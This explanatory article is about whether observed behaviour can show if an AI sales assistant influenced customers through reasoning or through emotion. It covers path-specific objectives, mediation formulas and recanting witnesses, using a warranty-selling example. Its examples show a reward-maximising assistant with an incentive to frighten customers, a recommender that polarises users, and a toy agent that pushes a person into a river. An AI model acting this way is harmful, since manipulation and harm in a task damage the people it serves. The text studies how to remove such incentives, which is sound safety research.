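# Identifying Which Cognitive Process Carried an Influence from Observable Human Behavior

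## Why an AI system would need to know how a person was influenced

An AI system that advises, teaches or sells changes what people do by changing what they think and feel. It may give someone evidence that they use to reason to a new conclusion, or it may stir an emotion that they then act on. Some proposals for non-manipulative AI let a system count only one of these two kinds of influence toward its goal. Such a system needs a way to tell which process was at work, and usually it can observe only what the person says and does. How much anyone can infer about the process from behavior is a question for causal statistics as much as for psychology and economics.

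Suppose a customer is buying a washing machine from an online shop. The shop's AI assistant tells them about appliance failures, including a true and alarming story about a machine that leaked overnight and ruined a kitchen, and the customer buys the extended warranty. They may have concluded that such failures are less rare than they had thought and that the warranty is worth its price. Or they may have pictured the flooded kitchen, become frightened and bought the warranty to relieve the fear, without changing their estimate of the risk. Both may have happened at once, and the shop's records would look the same in every case.

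The *inference route* is the part of an influence that works because the person updates a belief in response to evidence or argument. The *affect route* is the part that works because the person's mood or emotion changes.

Sales conversations like this one already take place. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI chats or to put AI sales agents on their websites. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how strong the effect can be in two experiments. In these, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a catalog in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among people using a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of people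 talking to a chatbot told to promote them. When the chatbot only listed sponsored titles first, 26.8% chose one, so most of the difference came from what the chatbot wrote.

Those percentages do not show whether readers learned something useful about the books or caught the chatbot's enthusiasm. Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the chosen book. People in the persuasion conditions kept their books about as often as people in the other conditions. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign of real conviction, but a feeling can also produce conviction.

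There is no agreed definition of manipulation that a designer could use to decide what an AI system must not do. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often contrast manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. They add that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence, and that understanding of how AI manipulation works is limited. One response is to change what the system gets credit for, without trying to define manipulation.

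### Causal diagrams and the baseline action

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows, each of which stands for a direct influence. In the warranty case, one chain of arrows runs from the assistant's message to the customer's estimate of the risk to the purchase, and another runs from the message to the customer's fear to the purchase. The estimate and the fear are *mediators*, variables that lie between a cause and its effect and carry some of the influence. There may also be an arrow from the fear to the estimate, since frightened people may judge a risk to be higher.

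An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and lets the effects follow the arrows. Any shop could intervene on the assistant's message by choosing it with a coin toss. It is hard to hold a customer's fear at a chosen level without directly changing anything else in their mind, though this intervention is easy to write in an equation.

Interventions let us ask about one route of influence at a time. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects test results partly by changing attendance. To isolate that part, we ask how students would have done if the lecture had stayed offline but attendance had been what it would have been with the lecture online. This question combines two scenarios, only one of which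 can happen to a given class.

The same construction works for the warranty. Would the customer have bought it if the story had changed their estimate of the risk but not their fear? To define what would have happened without the story, the designer chooses a *baseline action* to compare it with, such as a plain statement of the warranty's price and terms.

In an invented example, 10% of customers buy after the plain statement, 40% buy after the story, and 25% would buy in the mixed case, where the story changes belief but fear stays at its baseline level. The total effect of the story is 30 percentage points. Its *path-specific effect* along the inference route is 15 points, and the other 15 appear only if fear changes as well. The shop can observe the 10% and the 40% directly, but nobody observes the 25%, because no customer is ever in the mixed case.

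### Path-specific objectives

An agent that maximizes a reward will use whatever means raise it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as having an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can change its reward through that variable. The paper proves that, when the agent makes a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action through the variable to the reward. Its example is a recommender system rewarded for clicks, which may come to show polarizing posts because users with stronger opinions click more predictably. In the warranty diagram, a chain runs from the message through fear to the sale, so an assistant rewarded for sales can have an incentive to frighten people.

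Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to remove incentives of this kind. They first mark some part of the world as *delicate state*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. There may be no defensible ranking of better and worse beliefs for a machine to pursue, and even if there were, people might not trust the machine's designers to write it down.

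The designer chooses a baseline action and estimates the value the delicate state would have had if the agent had taken it. The agent then calculates the return each possible action would bring if the delicate state had that baseline value and everything else responded to the action as usual. Substituting the baseline value for the real one is called *imputing* it. The return calculated this way is the agent's *path-specific objective*, and the agent chooses the action that maximizes it. An ordinary agent maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), where a is the action, Z is the delicate state and U is the return. This agent instead maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)), where ā is the baseline action.

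The incentive disappears because the imputed value does not depend on what the agent does. Even if an action would really change the delicate state, the change never enters the score, so the agent gains nothing from it. The diagram used for scoring has no arrow into the delicate state from the agent's action or from anything the action affects. An agent that is optimal for that diagram therefore has no control incentive over the delicate state, by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. In the real world, the agent's actions can still affect that state, so *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) accurately describes the general strategy as deliberately giving a system an incorrect causal model.

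Suppose the invented example includes a second story that is more lurid and less informative. Half of all customers buy after hearing it, but only 12% would buy if their fear stayed at the baseline level. An assistant that maximizes sales tells the lurid story because it produces more sales (50% versus 40%). An assistant with a path-specific objective that treats fear as delicate tells the informative story because it would produce more sales with fear held at baseline (25% versus 12%).

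Farquhar and colleagues suggest several sources for the imputed value. The most principled is a simulation of what would happen under a default policy that the designer trusts. If no adequate simulation exists, the designer can write a rule for how the delicate state tends to evolve by itself, or use its present value and hope that it changes little.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can barge the person into the river, which brings no reward itself but opens the short way. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues then declare the person's position delicate and score the agent as if the person were still on the path. Under this scoring, the short way yields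 nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long way for 1.

If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short way. It responds to the delicate state as it finds it but gets no credit for changing it. Penalties on impact, by contrast, give an agent a reason to keep things as they are. As a check, Farquhar and colleagues evaluated both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which had not been part of either agent's reward. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent 1. The researchers acknowledge that a designer could have written that penalty into the reward from the start, but they intend the method for cases in which nobody knows what penalty to write.

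### Why split the person in two

The most cautious way to apply this to the warranty assistant is to treat the customer's whole mind as delicate. Some systems can still do useful work under that restriction. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and a recommender trained this way can still match posts to people's existing tastes. The restriction is a problem for an assistant whose job is to inform. If a customer wrongly believes that washing machines never fail, a message that corrects the error can lead to a sale only by changing a belief. With all beliefs held at their baseline values, the correction earns no more reward than the plain statement of terms, so the assistant has no incentive to offer it.

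Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He finds much to like in the idea of an AI that is indifferent to what people end up wanting after a conversation. He rejects it because he wants advanced AI to explain new and unintuitive things to people, and he does not think a system can do that well unless it aims at their understanding. His argument supports leaving beliefs in the agent's goal. But he also points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, so a system that influences people's beliefs will also shape their desires, and he knows of no principled line between good counsel and manipulation.

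A middle course is to represent the person with two variables in the diagram, one for inference and one for affect. The designer makes the path through the inference variable a *permitted path* and the path through the affect variable an *excluded path*. In the warranty case, the inference variable stands for what the customer believes about the machine, especially the probability that it will fail during the warranty period. The affect variable stands for the customer's emotional state, mainly fear.

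Farquhar and colleagues divided users in this way in a simulated recommender. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they thought a company may try to win loyalty by serving people well. Their method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, though some drift remained as a side effect, and loyalty changed as before. But the simulation's programmers had defined preferences and loyalty as separate quantities, and nobody has done the same for a customer's beliefs and fears.

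The distinction between inference and affect also differs from the one between legitimate influence and manipulation. A false story about appliance failures would influence the customer through inference, by giving them a false belief, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) counts deception as manipulation. A designer who permits influence through inference therefore still needs a separate rule about truth. A true but atypical story raises a milder version of the same problem.

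The same work also holds that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account, and a sensible person may well feel some fear of a flooded kitchen. In other cases, emotion clearly does distort a decision. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can sway judgment through cues unrelated to the merits of an argument. Yet according to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), testing whether an influence bypasses rationality does not reliably identify manipulation. People accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, but that rarely makes testimony manipulative. A designer who permits one route and excludes the other is therefore making a moral choice, and Farquhar and colleagues list such choices among the difficulties of their method.

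Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable has little practical effect if another variable can stand in for it. Here, if the stories that most raise customers' estimates of the risk are also the ones that frighten them most, an assistant credited only for the change in belief may keep telling the same stories.

Dividing the person also requires knowledge that the cautious version did not. If the customer's whole mind is delicate, the designer never has to ask how much of a sale was due to fear. Once belief counts and fear does not, the assistant's score depends on that amount, through the unobserved 25% in the invented figures. The assistant's *world model*, its internal model of how people respond to what it does, has to contain the right split between belief and fear.

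Farquhar and colleagues' method requires a causal graph, and they concede that in real settings it is unclear how to divide reality into variables. The method also requires at least partial observation of the delicate state, which they say can be hard for beliefs. The state may be hidden from the agent, provided that the designer knows it. In the barging example, the designers drew the graph and the person's position was visible. In the warranty case, however, neither the assistant nor the shop can see the customer's fear.

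### What it means for a route to be identifiable

A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if the data and stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten cannot work out either number, however many times they hear the total. More data fixes the problem of a small sample, but more data of the same kind does not make a quantity identifiable. Whether the inference route is identifiable depends heavily on what the data contain.

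Suppose the shop has only a log of messages sent and warranties bought. If the assistant tended to tell the story to customers who already seemed worried, those customers might have bought the warranty anyway. Without an assumption that rules this out, the shop cannot determine the story's total effect from the log, let alone how much of that effect came through each route.

If the shop runs an experiment and decides at random who hears the story, the difference between 40% and 10% is the story's total effect. But that difference does not determine how much of the effect came through inference and how much through fear. The story might work only by raising people's estimates of the risk in one population, and only by frightening them in another. Both populations can produce the same 40% and 10%, yet the effect through inference is 30 points in the first and zero in the second. Observing more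 customers would not make the two easier to tell apart.

The shop could add process measurements to the experiment. It could ask customers how likely they think a breakdown is, and record heart rate or some other sign of fear. With data on each mediator, the shop could divide the effect between belief and fear, but only under further assumptions. One assumption is that the answers and the heart rate track belief and fear. Another is that no hidden trait, such as an anxious temperament, makes people both more fearful and more willing to buy warranties. Even perfect measurement may not be enough if a permitted path and an excluded path begin with the same steps and then split, an arrangement known as a recanting witness.

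Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from effects within a single time step, experiments do not identify the path-specific effects their agents are supposed to maximize. Further assumptions about independence do identify them, and a designer can make those assumptions safely in a simulation, where the same simulated customer can hear the story in one run and the plain statement in the next. A real customer hears only one of the two, often in a conversation of many turns.

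## Splitting an effect by route when reasoning and feeling can both be measured

Suppose the shop tosses a coin to decide whether each customer hears the alarming story or the plain statement of terms. It then records, without error, whether the customer revised their belief about breakdowns (I = 1 if so, otherwise 0), felt frightened (F = 1 or 0) and bought the warranty (Y = 1 or 0). The shop still would not know what the same customer would have believed and felt after the other message, which it needs to know to split the effect between routes.

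### Nested counterfactuals

F(1) is the fear a given customer would feel after the story, and F(0) is the fear the same customer would feel after the plain statement. I(1) and I(0) are the corresponding beliefs, and Y(i, f) is what the customer would do with belief i and fear f. The customer would therefore do Y(I(1), F(1)) after the story and Y(I(0), F(0)) after the plain statement. The mixed case from the warranty example, in which the story changes belief but not fear, is Y(I(1), F(0)). This is a *nested counterfactual*, meaning that it takes the belief and the fear from two scenarios that cannot both happen and uses them as inputs to a third.

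In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) used such expressions to define effects along chosen routes without assuming that causes combine additively. If fear is the mediator, the *natural direct effect* of the story is the average of Y(I(1), F(0)) − Y(I(0), F(0)), the change in purchases when everything except fear responds to the story. The *natural indirect effect* is the average of Y(I(0), F(1)) − Y(I(0), F(0)), the change when only fear responds. "Direct" here means only "not through fear", so the direct effect includes the inference route.

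"Natural" means that each customer keeps the fear they would have had anyway, rather than a level the researcher sets for everybody. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. If a doctor fixed the aspirin at a positive dose, however, the drug would have an effect. A path-specific objective that imputes what a customer would have felt under the baseline action uses the natural direct effect.

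### The assumptions behind the split

Nobody observes the mixed case, so the shop has to calculate that case's average from records of the two real cases. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) lists four assumptions that together make this possible.

Two of the assumptions are fairly mild. *Consistency* means that the fear the shop records in a customer who heard the story is that customer's F(1). *Positivity* means that every combination the calculation needs sometimes occurs. If the story frightened everyone, the shop would have no record of how a calm customer reacts to it.

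The third assumption is that there are no hidden common causes. The coin toss ensures this for the message, but not for fear, which isn't randomly assigned. An anxious temperament could make customers both more easily frightened and more likely to buy, even if fear itself has no effect on buying. Researchers can address this by measuring such traits beforehand and comparing people with similar levels of them. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) illustrates this with a trial that assigned 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. To estimate how much of the workshops' effect on depression came from finding work, researchers had to adjust for how depressed people were at the start, since that probably affected both their job prospects and their later mood.

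The fourth assumption, *cross-world independence*, is the controversial one. Under it, knowing how frightened a customer would be after the plain statement would not help predict how that customer would respond to any given level of fear after the story. This could easily be false, because the people frightened by even a plain statement may be the same people who buy out of fear after hearing the story.

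Steen and Vansteelandt explain that no study design can check this, because it concerns one person under two conflicting treatments. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, allows one exception, when a researcher can return the person to their earlier state, for instance by waiting until a drug has left the body. A researcher can't return a customer to the state they were in before they heard a story about a flooded kitchen.

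Many researchers assume cross-world independence without stating it. A common type of causal model implies it by giving each variable its own source of random variation, independent of all the others. Another type, developed by the epidemiologist James Robins, assumes only independences that an experiment could in principle test, and does not imply cross-world independence. Whether the data determine the split therefore depends on which type of model the researcher uses.

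With all four assumptions in place, the average outcome in the mixed case follows from the *mediation formula*. For a treatment a, a baseline a′ and a mediator M, it is

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] × P(m | a′).

In the warranty example, the shop calculates separate purchase rates for frightened and calm customers who heard the story. It then averages the two rates, weighting them by the proportions of frightened and calm customers among those who heard the plain statement. If traits such as temperament matter, the shop does this within each group of similar customers and averages the results over the groups.

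### Two routes that never touch

Take a new set of invented figures. The story raises the chance that a customer revises their belief from 0.1 to 0.6, and the chance that they feel frightened from 0.2 to 0.7. Belief and fear do not affect each other, and the chance of a purchase is

P(buy) = 0.1 + 0.4I + 0.3F.

After the plain statement, the average chance of a purchase is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.20. After the story, it is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.55, so the total effect is 0.35. The mixed case combines the distribution of belief after the story with the distribution of fear after the plain statement, which gives an average chance of 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.40. The inference route accounts for 0.20 of the effect and the affect route for the remaining 0.15.

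Here, the effect through belief can also be calculated by multiplying two effects. The story raises the chance of a revised belief by 0.5, and a revised belief raises the chance of a purchase by 0.4, so the product is 0.20. Psychologists have long used this "product method", and Shpitser cites a 2011 finding that about 60% of recent papers in leading social psychology journals contained at least one mediation test. The method is safe only if the effects add up as they do here, and it relies on the same untestable assumption as the general formula.

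Suppose that customers who are both persuaded and frightened are especially likely to buy, so that P(buy) gains a further term of 0.2 × I × F. The total effect rises to 0.43. The change in belief raises P(buy) by 0.22 if fear stays at its baseline level and by 0.27 if fear has already risen. The extra 0.05 appears only when both change, and facts about the customers don't determine which route it belongs to. Under the four assumptions, the data determine all of these numbers, so the designer only has to choose a definition. A path-specific objective that imputes baseline fear credits the assistant with 0.22.

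### When fear shapes reasoning

Frightened people may judge the same evidence differently, so a realistic diagram needs an arrow from fear to belief. Let the chance of a revised belief be 0.06, plus 0.4 if the customer heard the story, plus 0.2 if they are frightened. These figures reproduce the earlier average rates of revised belief, 0.1 after the plain statement and 0.6 after the story. With the original purchase equation, the total effect is again 0.35. But there are now three paths from the message to the purchase: through belief alone, through fear alone, and through fear and then belief.

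The strictest designer excludes every path through fear. Fear then keeps its baseline distribution both where it affects the purchase directly and where it affects the customer's reasoning. In this mixed case, the chance of a revised belief is 0.06 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.50, the chance of a purchase is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the permitted effect is 0.16.

The shop's records contain everything needed for this calculation: how common fear is after the plain statement, how often frightened and calm customers revise their beliefs after the story, and how often people with each combination of belief and fear buy. Strict exclusion therefore leaves an identifiable effect if the four assumptions hold.

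A less strict designer might object that some fear helps people think. Someone frightened by the flooded kitchen may attend to the failure figures for the first time and reach a better estimate. This designer wants to allow fear to influence the purchase through belief and exclude only its direct effect on the purchase.

To score the story this way, the assistant needs the average of Y(I(1, F(1)), F(0)), where I(1, F(1)) is the belief the customer would form after the story, given the fear it causes. This expression contains both F(1) and F(0) for the same customer. The experiment shows that 70% of customers feel frightened after the story and 20% after the plain statement, but not how many would feel frightened after both. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

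*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives a general test for this difficulty. A variable R between the cause and the outcome is a *recanting witness* if a permitted path leads from the cause to R, and both a permitted path and an excluded path lead from R to the outcome. Like a court witness who tells one story and then takes it back, fear has to take its post-story value along one path and its baseline value along the other.

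Avin and colleagues proved that if there is a recanting witness, the path-specific effect cannot be identified, even from the results of every possible experiment, including those that set fear or belief directly. If there is no recanting witness and there are no hidden common causes, the effect can be identified from those experiments under a model that implies cross-world independence. Farquhar and colleagues cite this result, but a stray "no" in their restatement reverses it.

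Whether an effect can be split by route depends on the exact diagram, as an example from Avin and colleagues shows. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Both treatments affect survival. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. This question can't be answered because pneumonia is a recanting witness, affecting survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered because, in this diagram, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. Likewise, if fear influenced purchases only by changing beliefs, it could not be a recanting witness for the shop.

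### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A small example proves that the less strict designer's effect is not identifiable. Let U be a fair coin toss for each customer. Customers revise their belief exactly when they are frightened, so I = F. They buy when they are either persuaded or frightened but not both, so Y = I xor F. This behavior is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

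In the *steady model*, F = U whichever message the customer hears, so the story changes nobody's fear. In the *swap model*, F = U after the plain statement and F = 1 − U after the story, so the story reverses whether each customer is frightened.

Every experiment gives the same results in both models:

- If the shop varies only the message, half the customers feel frightened after either message. Belief always matches fear, so nobody buys.
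- If it could also set fear to a chosen value, belief would follow and again nobody would buy.
- If it could set belief but not fear, half the customers would still feel frightened, and half would buy.
- If it could set both, customers would buy exactly when the two values differed.

Belief and purchases depend on the message only through fear, so choosing the message as well makes no difference in the last three cases. Passive records add nothing either.

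To calculate the effect along the path from fear through belief to the purchase, we let belief respond to fear after the story but hold fear's direct influence on the purchase at the baseline. The outcome is then F(1) xor F(0). This is U xor U in the steady model, which is always 0, and (1 − U) xor U in the swap model, which is always 1. Since nobody buys after the plain statement, these values are also the permitted effects in the two models.

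An assistant scored on this effect would get zero for telling the story in the steady model and the highest possible score in the swap model. But the story leads to no extra warranty sales in either model. In the swap model, the effect along the excluded path is −1, which cancels the permitted effect.

The published proof by Avin and colleagues uses a less peculiar outcome, which always occurs if either of the witness's two values is 1, and occurs half the time otherwise. Two models in that proof also agree on every experiment, but in the mixed case the outcome has probability 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

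### How much the ambiguity matters

An effect that data do not determine exactly may still lie within a narrow range. In the warranty example with an arrow from fear to belief, the original purchase equation adds separate contributions from belief and fear, so the average in the mixed case depends only on how common each is, not on the overlap between F(1) and F(0). The less strict designer therefore gets an answer of exactly 0.20, with 0.16 through belief alone and 0.04 through fear and then belief. Avin and colleagues noted that linear models avoid the problem in this way.

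Adding the term 0.2 × I × F back to the purchase equation makes the overlap matter, but only slightly. The overlap can be anything from 0% to 20% of customers, which puts the permitted effect between 0.208 and 0.216. This range is narrow because its width is the product of three small numbers: the extra effect of belief and fear together (0.2), the effect of fear on belief (0.2) and the range of possible overlaps (0.2). The ambiguity is as large as possible in the coin example, where fear completely determines belief and the effect of each on purchases reverses depending on the other. A designer who permits fear to inform reasoning therefore needs to know how strongly the two interact before rejecting or trusting the method.

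Statisticians have also proposed identifiable substitutes. A *recanting-twin* effect replaces the witness's value on one of the branches with a random draw from its distribution among similar people, which removes the need to know the overlap within one person. This effect is zero whenever the path has no effect on anyone. It can also be zero when the path has a large effect. In the coin example, it is 0 in both models, although the true effect in the swap model is 1.

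Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, measured how often twin effects differ from natural effects in sign or ranking. They simulated 320 settings in which effects were nonlinear and could run in opposite directions for different people. Depending on the scenario, the twin effect had the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently from the natural effects in 15% to 56%. These rates depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's two counterfactual values, which nobody can observe. Le and colleagues deliberately chose difficult settings, and the twin and natural effects have the same sign if a path's effect has the same direction for everyone. But an alarming story could well persuade some customers and put others off, and an assistant that chooses between stories relies on the ranking.

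Nabi and Benkeser describe two further ways to avoid the cross-world assumption in ordinary mediation problems. One is to estimate *interventional effects*, which are the effects of a policy that sets each customer's fear to a random draw from the baseline distribution. These effects can be identified without the fourth assumption, but they may not describe how the story actually worked.

The *separable effects* approach splits the message itself. If the failure statistics act only on belief and the picture of the ruined kitchen acts only on fear, the shop can ask what the statistics would do alone, and it could test this by sending them without the picture. But the message may not divide this way, because some statistics are frightening and a vivid picture can also inform. Nabi and Benkeser consider such a split credible in carefully engineered settings, such as vaccine trials that separate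 the component producing immunity from the one producing side effects, but more contentious elsewhere.

### Conversations with many turns

Strict exclusion worked in a single exchange because belief did not feed back into fear. In a longer conversation, belief probably does affect fear. A customer who learns in the first turn that leaks are common may feel more afraid by the third. The first message then affects the purchase along a permitted path through the new belief, and along an excluded path through the new belief and the later fear. This makes belief the recanting witness, even though the designer excluded every path through fear.

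Farquhar and colleagues' objectives face this obstacle in the general case. They divide the world at each time step into delicate state and everything else, which they call robust state. An action changes the robust state at the next step. That state affects later rewards both directly, which their objective permits, and through the delicate state, which it excludes. The first robust state after the action is therefore a recanting witness. The problem does not arise within a single time step, because nothing between the action and the delicate state also lies on a permitted path.

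The problem also arises outside AI. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) develops a way to choose HIV treatments for their chemical effect alone, with patients' adherence held at a reference level. Its method is limited to effects that can be defined by assigning different treatment values to the arrows leaving the treatment. These effects are always identifiable if there are no hidden common causes and the sources of random variation are independent. The method doesn't cover cases with a recanting witness, because the routes there separate only after leaving the treatment. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) concludes that a recanting witness generally prevents identification in studies that treat people repeatedly, unless researchers add further restrictions.

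The simulations that Farquhar and colleagues rely on remove the obstacle. If both runs of a simulated customer use the same random numbers, F(1) and F(0) are both available, and their overlap can be counted. The programmer also builds in independent sources of variation, which would have to be assumed for real people.

The result is exact for the simulated customers. Whether it holds for real ones depends on how the simulator links a person's reactions to different messages, and experiments do not determine that link. A simulator built on the steady model and one built on the swap model would both match the results of every experiment the shop could run, but the first would score the story at 0 and the second at 1. A designer could run several simulators that fit the data and compare their scores. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that weaker assumptions could sometimes bound the effect.

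They point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive to control the delicate state, as long as the imputed value does not depend on the agent's action. A strict designer keeps this protection. The assistant may misjudge how much a story would increase sales if fear stayed at baseline, but its score does not reward frightening anyone. A designer who permits fear to act through reasoning loses the protection, because a chain of arrows again runs from the message through fear to the reward. The assistant then has an incentive to frighten customers whenever fear makes them revise their beliefs in favor of the warranty.

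## Splitting an effect when reasoning and feeling are hidden

Now suppose the shop knows only which message each customer heard and whether they bought the warranty. It again tosses a coin to decide who hears the story, and the story raises purchases from 20% to 60%. As in the earlier coin-toss experiment, these totals fit equally well whether the story works only by persuading customers or only by frightening them.

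Any split between inference and affect that adds up to 40 points fits the figures equally well. Inference could contribute 10 and affect 30, or inference 50 and affect −10 if fear puts some customers off. Trying more messages doesn't help by itself, because each new message adds one more total and two more unknown parts. The same is true if the shop analyzes younger and older customers separately.

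The shop can learn more about the split by assuming that some message works only through reasoning or only through feeling. For example, it might assume that a plain table of failure rates frightens no one, and so works only through reasoning. Without such an assumption, it needs a *proxy*, a measurable sign of a hidden variable.

### One imperfect quiz

Suppose that after hearing the message, but before deciding whether to buy, each customer answers a question about how often washing machines break down. A customer "passes" by giving the answer the story supports. Customers who have revised their belief pass 80% of the time. The others pass 30% of the time by guessing. The plain statement changes nobody's belief, so 30% of customers who hear it pass. Among those who hear the story, 55% pass, and 38% both pass and buy.

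If p is the share of customers persuaded by the story, then

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.55,

so p = 0.5. Next, let b be the share who are persuaded and also buy. Since 60% buy in total, 0.6 − b buy without being persuaded. If the quiz answer depends only on belief, then

0.8b + 0.3(0.6 − b) = 0.38,

so b = 0.4. Half the customers are persuaded and 80% of them buy. The other half are not, and 40% of them buy.

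So 40% of customers would have bought if the story had left everyone's belief unchanged but had all its other effects. The story raised purchases from 20% to 60%, and inference accounts for 20 of those 40 points, the rise from 40% to 60%. The other 20 points came about in some other way. The shop may attribute them to fear, but it can't tell from the quiz whether the cause was fear or something else, such as a growing liking for the assistant.

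A shop that treated the quiz answer as the belief itself would get a very different result. Of the customers who heard the story, 69% of those who passed the quiz bought the warranty, compared with 49% of those who failed, a gap of 20 points. The story raised the pass rate by 25 points, so the shop would estimate the indirect effect as 25% of that gap, or only 5 points. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) describes earlier research which found that random errors in a yes-or-no mediator generally make the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large.

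### How much depends on the error rates

The shop can observe the 30% pass rate directly, because nobody who hears the plain statement is persuaded. The 80% must come from another source, and the result is sensitive to it. If it were 90%, the same records would imply that the story persuaded 42% of customers and that inference accounts for only 14 points.

| Assumed pass rate among persuaded customers | Share of customers persuaded | Effect through inference |
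|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | 67% | 40 points |
| 70% | 63% | 33 points |
| 80% | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 42% | 14 points |
| 100% | 36% | 11 points |

All five rows fit the records perfectly. To choose among them, the shop would have to give the quiz to people it already knew were persuaded, and it has no independent way to find such people. People persuaded by the story would also have to pass at the same rate as the people used to calibrate the quiz.

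Hochstedler Webb and Wells developed a way to estimate a proxy's error rates without knowing anyone's true state. It models the error rates as a logistic function of measured traits that affect the proxy's accuracy, such as education for a quiz. It also requires the correct-classification rates for the two groups to add up to more than 1. The quiz's rates add up to 1.5 (0.8 + 0.7), but the shop would still have to assume that the error rates follow a logistic function.

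### The other assumptions

The calculation also assumes that a customer's quiz answer is unrelated to buying once we know their belief. Suppose instead that the story persuades nobody but frightens half the customers. Frightened customers guess high and pass 80% of the time, and 80% of them buy. Calm customers pass 30% of the time, and 40% of them buy. The shop would again record 55% passing, 60% buying and 38% doing both, although no part of the effect ran through inference. The shop can use these figures to calculate how two groups of customers differ in their answers and buying, but it has to assume that the groups differ in belief.

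Splitting the effect also requires that no hidden factor influences both belief and buying. A trusting nature could influence both, and so could fear, if it makes people more receptive to the failure figures as well as more eager for the warranty. Either would make the 40-point gap between persuaded and unpersuaded customers larger than the effect of persuasion.

Finally, the calculation measures the effect of belief in people in whatever emotional state the story produced, not in people whose fear is at baseline. The two effects are equal if belief and fear don't interact, but the shop can't check for an interaction in the group that heard the plain statement, because nobody in that group is persuaded. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) relies on a similar no-interaction assumption to correct for random noise in a mediator.

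### A second proxy instead of known error rates

*Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a second proxy can replace known error rates. Let W be the result of the first quiz and Z the answer to another yes-or-no question about breakdowns. The shop doesn't know the error rates of either. Among customers who heard the story, 70% of those with Z = 1 pass the first quiz and 72% buy, while 40% of those with Z = 0 pass and 48% buy.

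The method looks for a *bridge function*, which here means one number for passing the first quiz, h(1), and another for failing it, h(0). The average of these numbers in each Z group has to equal the group's purchase rate:

0.7h(1) + 0.3h(0) = 0.72
0.4h(1) + 0.6h(0) = 0.48

The solution is h(1) = 0.96 and h(0) = 0.16. The shop applies these numbers to the quiz results of customers who heard the plain statement, 30% of whom passed. The average is 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.40, which matches the earlier figure for the mixed case, and inference again accounts for 20 points.

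The proof starts from the assumption that Z is related to purchases and to W only through belief. The two Z groups then differ only in how many persuaded customers they contain, so numbers that reproduce the purchase rate in both groups must also reproduce it among persuaded and unpersuaded customers separately. If W depends only on belief, the numbers remain correct for the mix of beliefs after the plain statement.

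The middle step needs a *completeness* condition, which roughly means that Z must vary enough with the hidden variable. In the example, Z must be more common among persuaded customers than among the rest, or the two equations would be identical. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) explains the general case using matrices and notes that Z needs at least as many categories as the hidden variable. If customers could be unpersuaded, half persuaded or fully persuaded, a yes-or-no question would give the shop only two equations, which is too few for three groups.

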